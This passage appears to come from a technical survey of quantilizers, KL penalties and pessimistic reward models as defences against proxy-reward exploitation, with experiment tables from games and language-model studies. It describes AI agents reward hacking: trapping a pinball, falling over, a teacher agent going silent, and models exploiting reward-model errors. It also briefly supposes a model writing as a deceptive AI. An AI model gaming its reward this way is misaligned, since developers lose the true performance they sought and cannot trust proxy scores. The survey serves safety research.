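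If the hidden reward has only a lower limit, all the hidden benefits might belong to actions below the quantilizer's cutoff. The quantilizer then suffers the full loss of c whatever it does. A maximizer might suffer the same loss, but it gets more proxy reward. An imitator avoids this loss because it takes every action as often as the base distribution does.

If there is no limit to how good or bad unforeseen effects can be, even a small departure from imitation can be disastrous. An ordinary human decision might have enormous unforeseen effects that are as likely to be good as bad. People's decisions would then do no hidden harm on average, but an agent that made the same decisions in different proportions could keep the bad effects and lose the good ones.

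Under Carey's theorems, quantilization's safety guarantee holds even if a single action's hidden cost is arbitrarily large, provided the base distribution takes that action rarely enough to keep the average cost low. Unlimited hidden benefits, however, remove the guarantee. A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a blog post about building quantilizers from language models, was more pessimistic, commenting that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden cost can be arbitrarily large. The post's author agreed and doubted that useful limits on the cost exist.

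Even then, some knowledge of how good the proxy is can bring a guarantee back. Liu and colleagues assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the base policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under that policy. If a new policy has an average proxy reward of m, its true reward improves on the base policy by at least

r·m − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − m²),

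where χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. For a quantilizer, χ² is at most 1/q − 1, which is 9 at q = 0.1. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth has an average of m = 1.75. The quantilizer is then sure to gain at least 0.52 standard deviations of true reward if r = 0.9, but the guarantee disappears if r is below about 0.81. That is a demanding requirement for a proxy, though the actual gain could be much larger than the guaranteed one.

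### Carey's games

*Quantilization*, an entry on an AI safety wiki, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Experiments with quantilizers are early and small. Carey tested them in three video games and simulations, each with a proxy that a strong optimizer could exploit.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did | Quantilizer compared with imitator |
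|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, about the same at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

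The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate the best-scoring fraction of recorded human games. They earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks, but this was easy because the maximizers did very badly. Plain imitation also beat the maximizers in all three. Ranking the games by the proxy clearly helped only in Hopper.

The theory predicted a different result. Carey expected the best results in pinball, because it is the only one of the three tasks where the hidden reward has an upper limit (it is zero unless the agent traps the ball). Carey notes that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, while these agents learned imperfectly from a finite number of games. The top 1% was about 38 of 3,835 games in Hopper, nine of 901 in Mountain Car and four of 380 in pinball. A network trained on only the four best games of pinball may play worse than one trained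 on all 380.

### A gridworld with a false reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler setting in which the observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a robot gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. The paper's quantilizer first visits every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold δ, goes there and stays.

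The test used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is the ordinary maximizer. Softmax is a version that acts more randomly, favoring actions with higher estimated values. The last row gives the calculated reward for an agent that picks at random among the false tile and the goals.

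| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Random choice among high-scoring tiles | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning found the false tile and stayed there. The quantilizers observed about as much reward as Q-learning but earned far more true reward, especially when there were several goals. Their results varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.45) because each run depended on a random choice of tile.

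With two or four goals, the quantilizers did about as well as the calculation predicts. With one goal they did worse, and at δ = 0.8 they did much worse. This is strange because all three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they should admit the same tiles. An average of 0.05 would fit an agent that ended up on the goal in only about one run in 20. Perhaps the agent often settled on the false tile before it had a good estimate of the goal's value, but Everitt and colleagues don't explain the result.

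They also prove a guarantee. If at most a fraction f of states report false rewards, a quantilizer with the threshold δ = 1 − √f falls short of the best possible reward by at most

1 − (1 − √f)²

per step, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one state in 1,000 is false, the loss is at most 0.06. But this assumes that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common, so that at least half the states are worth 0.5 or more. The gridworld doesn't meet the last condition, since most of its tiles are worth 0.1. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version for tasks where the agent has to keep moving. It has a much weaker guarantee, and they call it unsuitable for practical use because it has to estimate the value of every possible policy.

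Whether randomness helps depends on where it is added. Suppose one action leads to a good state, and 99 other actions lead to a state with a false reward. An agent that sometimes acts at random will nearly always end up in the state with the false reward. The quantilizer chooses at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of picking the good one. It would lose this advantage if its base distribution were uniform over the 100 actions, so the designer has to choose that distribution with some care.

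Choosing at random reduces the harm from false rewards only because those rewards aren't randomly placed from the agent's point of view, since they are what a maximizer looks for. Everitt and colleagues compare this to sorting algorithms that shuffle their input to protect against an unlucky order, which is useful only because real inputs aren't random. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves something similar for language models. If a reward model's errors follow a bell curve, always returning the best-scoring answer exploits those errors more and more as the number of samples grows, while a suitably randomized choice keeps the exploitation below a fixed limit.

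Everitt and colleagues also estimate what a quantilizer would give up in a boat-racing game, where a well-known agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning. By giving up about 20% of the proxy reward, a quantilizer could choose among a wide range of winning strategies and would earn much more true reward than it would by circling.

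### The three routes again

Comparing quantilization directly with worst-case planning requires a base distribution over the three routes. Suppose people take the known route 90% of the time, idle 9% of the time and take the new route 1% of the time. The proxy ranks the new route first, then the known route, then idling. At q = 0.1, the top tenth of the distribution consists of the new route's 1% and 9 of the known route's 90 percentage points. The quantilizer therefore takes the new route 10% of the time and the known route 90% of the time.

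In Case B, where the new route is worth 7 on average, it earns 0.9·6 + 0.1·7 = 6.1. In Case A, where the new route is worth −1, it earns 0.9·6 − 0.1·1 = 5.3.

| Agent | Case A | Case B | Case C | Chance of the new route's bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan on the same information | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0% in A, 10% in B and C |
| Proxy maximizer | −1 | 7 | 7 | 10% |
| Imitator | 5.39 | 5.47 | 5.41 | 0.1% |
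| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.04 | 1% |
| Worst-case planner | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0% |

The quantilizer is never the best of the four agents in these cases, but its cost of caution is always below 1. The maximizer gives up 7 in Case A, and the worst-case planner gives up 7 in Case C. The small extra risk that made the worst-case planner idle in Case C hardly affects the quantilizer, which doesn't look for the worst possibility on each route. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the quantilizer's ranking unchanged, so its choice doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero, as a worst-case planner's can.

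On the other hand, the quantilizer ignores the probabilities. It takes the new route just as often in Case A as in Case B, although anyone who knew the probabilities would avoid it in Case A. The designer can fix this by ranking routes by their expected true reward instead of the proxy. The new route then comes last in Case A, and the quantilizer always takes the known route and earns 6.

In Case A, the quantilizer also does slightly worse than the imitator. Imitation works well here because people already choose a good route 90% of the time. If people idled 90% of the time and took the known route only 9% of the time, the top tenth would stay the same, so the quantilizer would still earn 6.1 in Case B, while the imitator would earn only 0.61. Quantilization therefore helps most when the base distribution is safe but mediocre.

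At q = 0.01, the new route fills the whole top fraction, so the quantilizer takes it every time, as the maximizer does, and earns −1 in Case A. The two behave the same whenever q is no larger than the base probability of the top-ranked action. Whether a given q protects against an overrated action therefore depends on how common that action is in the base distribution, which the designer may not know.

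The agents also differ in what the designer must supply and in how they treat novelty.

| Agent | What the designer must supply | What it does with an unfamiliar option |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | A proxy reward | Takes it if the proxy scores it highest |
| Imitator | A base distribution | Takes it as often as the base distribution does |
| Quantilizer | A proxy reward, a base distribution and q | Takes it up to 1/q times as often as the base distribution does |
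| Worst-case planner | A set of plausible rewards and often a reference point | Avoids it if any plausible reward makes it bad enough |

The worst-case planner never entered the new cell from the earlier example, even in the version where entering was worth 330 on average. If people enter such cells 1% of the time and the proxy ranks entering first, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 enters 10% of the time and earns 33 on average, a tenth of what it would earn by always entering. If people never enter such cells, the quantilizer doesn't either.

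The worst-case method of Liu and colleagues treats novelty in much the same way. Its worst case is arbitrarily bad where the base policy never goes, because the correlation between the proxy and true rewards doesn't limit how low the true reward could be there.

### Many decisions in a row

In Case A, the quantilizer has a 1% chance of disaster on each trip, so its chance of at least one disaster in 100 trips is 63%, compared with about 10% for the imitator. If harms add up from trip to trip, the expected total is still at most 1/q times what people would have caused. But a limit that is tolerable for one decision may not be for a hundred.

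The risk is much greater when the harm depends on a combination of actions that are each quantilized separately. Suppose a keypad opens a dangerous door when someone enters the right ten digits. If the base distribution presses keys at random, its chance of opening the door is 1 in 10 billion. An agent that quantilizes each digit separately at q = 0.1 picks from the top tenth of the ten keys, which is one key, so it can enter any code, including the one that opens the door. The factor of 1/q = 10 applies once for each digit, making the harm up to 10 billion times likelier.

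The agent can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans. If it picks from the top tenth of complete ten-digit codes, its chance of opening the door is at most 1 in a billion. But it then loses most of the benefit of optimizing. Suppose a task consists of 100 independent decisions whose scores follow the same bell curve. Quantilizing each decision at q = 0.1 raises the total score by about 175 standard deviations of a single decision. Quantilizing the whole plan at q = 0.1 raises it by only about 17.5, because high and low scores partly cancel, so the total varies only 10 times as much as a single score. Unless there is good reason to believe that the harms from separate decisions simply add up, the designer has to choose between a tenth of the improvement and an almost worthless guarantee.

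Laidlaw and colleagues addressed the problem that many small changes in an agent's actions can lead it to very different states. They penalized their agent for departing from the base policy, whereas a quantilizer obeys a fixed limit. Their tests still bear on the idea of staying near trusted behavior, and they are newer and more realistic than those of Carey and of Everitt and colleagues. Penalizing changes in how often the agent visits each state worked better than penalizing changes in its actions alone. In some environments, they found it hard to tune the action-only penalty so that it both prevented reward hacking and allowed a meaningful improvement over the base policy.

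### Is a capable base distribution still safe?

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer gains power only by giving up safety. The natural way to build one for open-ended tasks is to train a language model on human text, ask it how a good person would accomplish the task, take many samples, and choose among the best. With few samples, the answer is about as safe and useful as one from an ordinary person, who is unlikely to take over the world or solve quantum chemistry.

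A quantilizer gains little capability for the safety it gives up, at least if proxy scores follow a bell curve. The table gives the quantilizer's average proxy score in standard deviations above the base distribution's average.

| q | Average proxy score | Limit on hidden harm, relative to the base distribution | Samples needed per answer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 time | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times | 10 |
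| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times | 1,000 |

Each further step multiplies the possible harm and the computation by ten but raises the score by less than one standard deviation. The post concludes that quantilizing probably can't compete with training a larger model for longer. A small q would gain much more if the scores had a heavier tail, with a few rare actions far better than the rest. A commenter pointed out that developers could avoid most of the repeated sampling by training a second model on the selected answers.

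The designer could instead make the base distribution more capable, for example by asking the model to write as an extremely capable person. But this also makes dangerous plans more likely. The model might write as a brilliant biologist whose invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. With enough samples, it might even write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. The guarantee still holds, but it limits expected harm to a multiple of the base distribution's expected harm, which is no longer small.

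Another commenter replied that nobody proposed quantilizers as a way to make language models safer. Quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers on tasks where the base distribution is safe and the agent doesn't have to filter very hard to succeed. This seems right, and it narrows their use considerably. They suit tasks that people can already do fairly well on a good day, but not tasks that nobody has ever come close to doing, because a successful plan may be so rare under the base distribution that q would have to be tiny.

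A proxy may also make errors that are common before any optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed proxies for the same small set of outputs. Both overrate some output by as much as 0.9. The first makes its worst errors on rare outputs, so mild optimization raises the average true reward from about 0.31 under the base distribution to about 0.67, before stronger optimization lowers it. The second overrates an output that is easy to reach from the base distribution, so selecting for a high score lowers the true reward from the beginning. A quantilizer would have the same trouble, since its guarantee depends on the average error under the base distribution, not on the largest error.

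The designer could try to measure that average by checking a sample of ordinary outputs, but *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that a proxy can agree with the true reward on typical outputs and still badly overrate a few rare ones. In the example of one harmful action in 10,000, a check of 1,000 ordinary actions has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The paper proposes looking for examples among the outputs that optimization would favor, partly by sampling from a model already optimized for the flawed proxy.

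### When the base distribution is itself a guess

Nobody can write down how likely people are to do each possible thing, so in practice the base distribution will usually be a model that has learned to imitate them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) identify a problem with this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. A Bayesian imitator considers many programs that could have produced the human behavior it has observed. For each program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event E happens, and then predicts that people will do whatever maximizes the reward. Nothing observed before E counts against the longer program, just as no observation could rule out certain disasters for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent.

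If the longer program needs 20 extra bits, the imitator gives it at least about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. This kind of uncertainty made the pessimistic agent safer, but it makes the imitator less safe, because the imitator assigns some probability to people suddenly behaving like a maximizer, even if they never would.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise a one-in-a-million chance of this behavior to 1 in 10,000. With q at one in a million, the quantilizer could behave this way every time. The usual guarantee doesn't help, because people may do much less harm on average than their imitator would. More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

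They tested part of this argument on Mixtral, a language model from 2023. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's KL divergence from the original model, which is the average of ln(Q/D) over the agent's own behavior. A quantilizer's KL divergence is at most ln(1/q), so a limit of 10 allows a quantilizer with q as small as 1/22,000.

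With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so silence reliably earned reward. Making the conversation go silent used much of the limit, but keeping it silent used almost none. With a limit of 10, the agent managed this only some of the time. Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the original model's teaching 85% of the time over the agent with a limit of 10, and 89% of the time over the agent with a limit of 20. The researchers doubt that even one human conversation in 22,000 would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to a student's remarks.

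The experiment does not test quantilization, because the agent searched for the best policy within its KL limit, whereas a quantilizer picks at random from everything above its cutoff. The KL limit is also looser. It allows a 1% chance of an action that the base distribution takes with probability 10^−200, because the divergence is then only about 4.6. A quantilizer with the same KL limit could make that action at most about 100 times likelier, so it would still almost never take it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this difference can matter when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not extremely rare. Some policies then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty while doing no better than the base model on the true reward. The reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, but they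 warn that future ones may not.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so an action the demonstrator would never take gets a probability of zero. Where the plausible models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. The probability of asking goes to zero over time. The imitator could also serve as a base distribution for a quantilizer. However, Cohen and colleagues don't know how to compute it efficiently, so they could not test it.

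## Does caution make language models worse or better?

Nobody can yet compute Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator, but researchers have tested simpler forms of caution on language models. They often use math problems, which have known answers, so the share of correct answers can stand in for the true reward. The proxy reward comes from a reward model, usually a network trained to predict human ratings.

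### Why more attempts can lead to worse answers

Best-of-N is a popular way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If one answer in five is right, ten attempts include at least one right answer 89% of the time.

More attempts also turn up more of the rare answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are right, one in 1,000 is wrong but gets the highest score, and all the others are wrong and get low scores. Best-of-N then returns a right answer whenever the sample contains a right answer and no overrated one. The probability of this is

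0.999^N − 0.799^N.

| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 59% | 96% | 94% | 60% | 2% |

Best-of-N becomes more accurate with extra attempts as long as they mainly add right answers. Accuracy falls once the attempts are likely to include an answer that the proxy reward overrates, and with enough attempts it drops below the accuracy of a single answer.

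Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that in some cases Best-of-N loses about √N·ε of true reward, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε² is the reward model's squared error, averaged over the base model's answers. A small average can hide a large error on a rare answer. If all the error falls on an answer that the base model gives one time in N, the error there is √N·ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model with ε = 0.02 could therefore overrate a one-in-100 answer by 0.2 and a one-in-2,500 answer by 1.

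### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reverses a method for making agents explore. A curious agent earns a bonus in states where a small network makes bad predictions, because large errors suggest that the agent hasn't been there before. Yu and colleagues subtract the prediction error instead, so unfamiliar answers score lower.

Their small network predicts part of what goes on inside the reward model. As the reward model reads a question x and an answer y, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. Call the list from one fixed layer h(x,y). The small network P learns to predict that list, using the language model's own answers to practice questions. Nobody has to mark which of these answers are right. The cautious score is

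r(x,y) − λ · ‖P(x,y) − h(x,y)‖²,

where r is the reward model's score. Yu and colleagues rescale both terms to have the same average and spread. In the experiments, λ works as a mixing weight, so λ = 0 means the reward model alone and λ = 1 means the penalty alone.

They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with the OASST reward model. The small network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. MATH-500 has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard tests other kinds of reasoning. The table shows accuracy at the best N, the number of answers sampled per question, and then at N = 512.

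| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy by 9.6 points at N = 512 and peak accuracy by 3.3 points, so it would have helped even a developer who knew the best N. Even with caution, accuracy fell slightly after its peak.

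On BigBench-Hard, the best method ignored the reward model and picked the most typical of 512 answers, which was right 22.1% of the time. Picking the answer the reward model scored highest was right at most 17.3% of the time. All three methods return the same answer when there is only one to choose from (N = 1), so a single answer can't be right much more often than that. Here the useful part of the cautious score was its preference for typical answers, and including the proxy reward lowered accuracy.

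Yu and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty on GSM8K. For comparison, they tried a common version of the curiosity method in which the small network predicts a random network's output instead of the reward model's features.

| What the small network predicts | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's features, accuracy at the best N | 78.9% | 79.5% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 82.1% | 81.3% |
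| Reward model's features, accuracy at N = 512 | 71.2% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Random network, accuracy at the best N | 78.9% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Random network, accuracy at N = 512 | 71.2% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 74.9% | 72.9% |

With the reward model's features, more caution improved both the peak and the result at N = 512 up to λ = 0.8, and only the last step, which discards the reward, lowered either. With the random network, more caution improved the result at N = 512 but steadily lowered the peak, which is the tradeoff one would expect if caution reduced capability. Both penalties target unfamiliar answers, but only the first uses the reward model's own features to measure unfamiliarity.

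A larger version of the predictor P matched the reward model's features more closely but was no better at detecting odd answers. Accuracy at N = 512 was about 80% with the larger version and 82% with a lightweight one. The larger network seems to have predicted the odd answers well too, so they no longer stood out.

Some of the improvement comes from formatting. The prompt told the model to put a marker before its final number. In one example, the answer with the highest reward out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the marker, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer with the marker from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easy problems most answers contain the right number but not all follow the format. Formatting may also explain the 1.7% on BigBench-Hard. Many of its questions are multiple-choice, so guessing would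 score higher, and the reward model was probably picking answers that the grader couldn't read. Following instructions is useful, but these gains don't all reflect better reasoning.

The paper also has a theorem for a simplified case in which both rewards are linear and the answers' features follow a bell curve. The reward model is right about familiar features but also responds to unfamiliar ones, which have no effect on the true reward. If the two parts of its score vary equally, Best-of-N gets only 71% of the improvement that a perfect reward model would get, however large N is. The cautious version's loss stays below a fixed limit as the possible improvement grows, so its share of that improvement approaches 100%. But the theorem assumes that unfamiliar features never make an answer better, so it leaves out cases where caution would miss a better answer.

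The experiments have a similar bias, because the language model has only three billion parameters and the reward model is weak. A stronger reward model would make fewer errors for caution to correct. Yu and colleagues chose OASST because it did better on GSM8K than two other reward models of similar size, but all three showed the same rise and fall.

### Limiting the whole distribution

Huang and colleagues had tested caution with stronger reward models a year earlier. Their method adjusts the probabilities of answers instead of their scores. If D(y) is the base model's probability of answer y, the method aims to return it with probability

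D(y) · max(0, (r(y) − c)/β),

where the cutoff c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers below the cutoff have no chance. Above it, an answer's chance grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds c, whereas a quantilizer would raise all these answers by the same factor. Suppose the base model gives four answers equally often. A larger β then spreads the choice more widely.

| Score of the answer | β = 0.05 | β = 0.25 | β = 1 |
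|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 40% | 31% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 36% |

The method samples N answers, estimates c from them, and goes through them one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. In Best-of-N, N determines both how much computing is needed and how hard the method optimizes. In this method, β controls the optimization separately, so extra samples only make the result more accurate.

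Let C measure how far the best answers are from the base model's usual ones. (It is the average, over the best answers, of how many times likelier they are than under the base model.) With enough samples, the cautious method loses at most about

√C·ε + β·C + ε²/β,

leaving out constants. If β is too large, the middle term dominates and the method misses good answers. If β is too small, the last term dominates and it exploits the reward model's errors. With the best β, the loss is about √C·ε, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee much less. Best-of-N can lose about ε^(2/3) even at its best N. For ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, if C and the constants are close to 1.

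The experiments tested both methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the base model, with Best-of-N first and the cautious method second. The MMLU questions cover math and chemistry.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.61, 0.87 | −5.61, −0.71 | 3.32, 3.41 |
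| Gemma (2 billion) | 4.10, 5.61 | 7.57, 14.29 | 15.36, 18.36 |
| Llama (3 billion) | 12.12, 12.03 | 25.41, 24.48 | 41.74, 41.47 |
| Armo (7 billion) | 13.12, 12.44 | 16.20, 21.12 | 21.72, 26.72 |

Caution never lowered performance by more than a point in these twelve comparisons, and it raised it by more than six points in two of them. It made almost no difference with the Llama reward model. Huang and colleagues warn that many of the differences are not statistically significant. They also used the best β for each case but did not tune N for Best-of-N, which favors the cautious method.

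They suspect the differences are small because answers to these questions are graded only as right or wrong. With such grading, their theory predicts that Best-of-N is already close to optimal if N is well chosen. They expect a larger gap when the grading is finer, for example when it covers every step of a proof.

Yu and colleagues consider this method too conservative in practice. It limits departures from the base model whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them, and it rarely beats Best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Their own penalty beat Best-of-N with the best N on all three tests. The two papers share an author, Adam Block. Which method is better depends on what a developer knows about the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues' guarantee holds for any pattern of errors with a given average size, including the worst one. Yu and colleagues' penalty has no comparable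 guarantee, but it gains more if the errors fall on answers that their small network finds hard to predict.

### Keeping a trained model near its starting point

Developers also use reward models to train language models. The usual precaution is to maximize

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ D),

where π is the model in training and D is the model before this stage. As with the KL limits described earlier, the divergence grows as the new model gives answers that the old one would rarely have given. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls the penalty a key ingredient of training from human feedback, although developers have to estimate it because they can't compute it exactly for a language model.

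Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* how much this precaution can help. They trained Pythia-1b, a small language model, to summarize posts, and a larger language model compared its summaries with human-written ones. Before training on rewards, Pythia-1b won 25.6% of the comparisons.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
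|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

With the ordinary reward model, removing the penalty left the language model far worse than it had started, a clear case of reward hacking. The penalty raised the win rate by 33 points.

The second row is for a reward model that is itself cautious. In each round of its training, it selects the best of 64 answers, and Xu and colleagues then adjust it to reduce

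[score of the selected answers − score of ordinary answers] + b · [error in predicting human preferences].

The first part lowers the scores of answers the reward model currently rates too highly. The second part keeps it from lowering every score, because the scores must still be consistent with which answers people preferred.

When the reward model was already pessimistic, adding a KL penalty as a second form of caution lowered the score by 4.8 points. Without the penalty, the trained model had a KL divergence of 114, about ten times as much as with it, so a model can move a long way from its starting point and still improve.

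Pessimism made less difference when compared with standard practice, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. On summaries, the pessimistic method won 40.8% of comparisons and standard practice won 40.2%. In a second test, the model had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, and the same program that supplied the training preferences measured the true reward. The pessimistic method scored 98.3 and standard practice 91.8. Both tests used small models, and another language model, which can also be wrong, judged the summaries.

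Fixing a known flaw in the proxy can work better than adding caution. Human raters tend to like long answers, so training on their preferences often makes a model wordy. *ODIN* (2024) reports that a larger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, made answers shorter but lowered the model's win score. *ODIN* instead trains a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for everything else, and discards the length output before training the language model. This produced better answers at a given length than tuning the training settings did.

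### How much improvement does a KL penalty block?

A program can often check the answer to a math or coding problem, so the proxy reward is nearly accurate for the task itself. Caution then prevents fewer errors and can sacrifice more capability. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B to solve problems by rewarding correct final answers. They also tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, and measured its calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right.

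| | Before training | Trained without KL penalty | Trained with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math (MATH) | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.125 |

The penalty blocked half of the improvement in math, but it also prevented almost all of the damage to factual accuracy and most of the damage to calibration. The reward measured math correctly but left out other things the developer cares about.

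Li and colleagues attribute the damage to how the reward works. It strengthens every step that led to a correct final answer, including mistaken steps that happened to do no harm, and weakens every step that led to a wrong one, including the good steps. In a version that learned only from wrong answers, the math score fell from 0.41 to 0.29 without a KL penalty but only to 0.40 with one. So the penalty can help even with the task the reward measures, if the training signal is crude enough.

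The penalty for departing from the old model blocks improvement because it has no upper limit. Suppose the old model would write a certain word one time in a million and the new model writes it half the time. The penalty is based on the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, which is 13.1 and may outweigh any reward. Li and colleagues replace the old model in this ratio with a mixture of the old and new models. If the new model makes up 80% of the mixture, the logarithm is only 0.22, and it can never get much larger. They report that this matches the math results of training without a penalty while restoring the old model's calibration and factual accuracy. But the mixture lowers the penalty for anything the model does confidently because the reward favors it, whether that is solving equations in a new way or fooling the grader. The method therefore seems safest when the grader is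 hard to fool.

*APO* (2025) finds a similar pattern in models that work with both images and text. Without a KL penalty, the model learned faster and got better at reasoning, but its training was less stable and it did worse on general tests than the model with the penalty. Some developers now leave the penalty out when a program can check the answers.

The strength of the penalty is hard to set. *ARMOR* (2026) continued training a model at the stage where too much optimization starts to hurt, and tested it on competition math. Without a penalty, performance fell immediately. With a penalty strength of β = 0.1, it improved briefly and then became unstable. At β = 1, the penalty acted equally on all departures from the reference model, which would include useful ones.

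In long training runs, the KL term can grow until it outweighs the reward and the model almost stops changing. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) avoids this by occasionally replacing the reference model with a more recent version of the model in training, which then continues to improve. Each reset weakens the protection, because the penalty then measures change from the newer reference instead of the original model. If each stage allows an answer to become ten times as likely, five stages allow it to become 100,000 times as likely as it was at the start.

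The penalty can also adapt to the model's behavior. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), the original model makes small corrections to the new model's answers, and the constraint tightens or loosens depending on how much correction they need. In dialogue and coding tasks, this led to much higher rewards while training stayed stable. However, higher rewards show improvement only if the reward is accurate, and the original model can't correct flaws it doesn't detect.

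A weak KL penalty may only postpone the problem when the reward itself is wrong. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for being certain of their answers, which is a poor proxy for correctness. In a small model, a KL penalty delayed the collapse of training but did not prevent it. In a larger model, it helped moderately but did not substantially raise final accuracy.

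### A penalty that grows faster

Reward hacking can occur even when the KL divergence is small. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely, so its KL divergence is at most ln N. For N = 512, that limit is 6.2 nats, yet the accuracy of Yu and colleagues' model on GSM8K fell from its peak of 79.3% to 71.5%.

The χ² divergence is much more sensitive than KL to rare answers. For each answer the new model gives, KL counts the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become, while χ² counts the ratio itself, minus 1. An answer that is now 1,000 times likelier counts as 6.9 under KL and as 999 under χ². In the earlier example, an agent with a KL limit could take an action 1% of the time even though the base distribution gave it a probability of 10^−200. That policy's χ² divergence would be about 10^196.

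Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two in the simulators described earlier and on a chatbot. For the chatbot, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table shows median true rewards, where higher is better. As before, the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands, and each figure is for the penalty strength that performed best.

| Setting | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | KL penalty on states and actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
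|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
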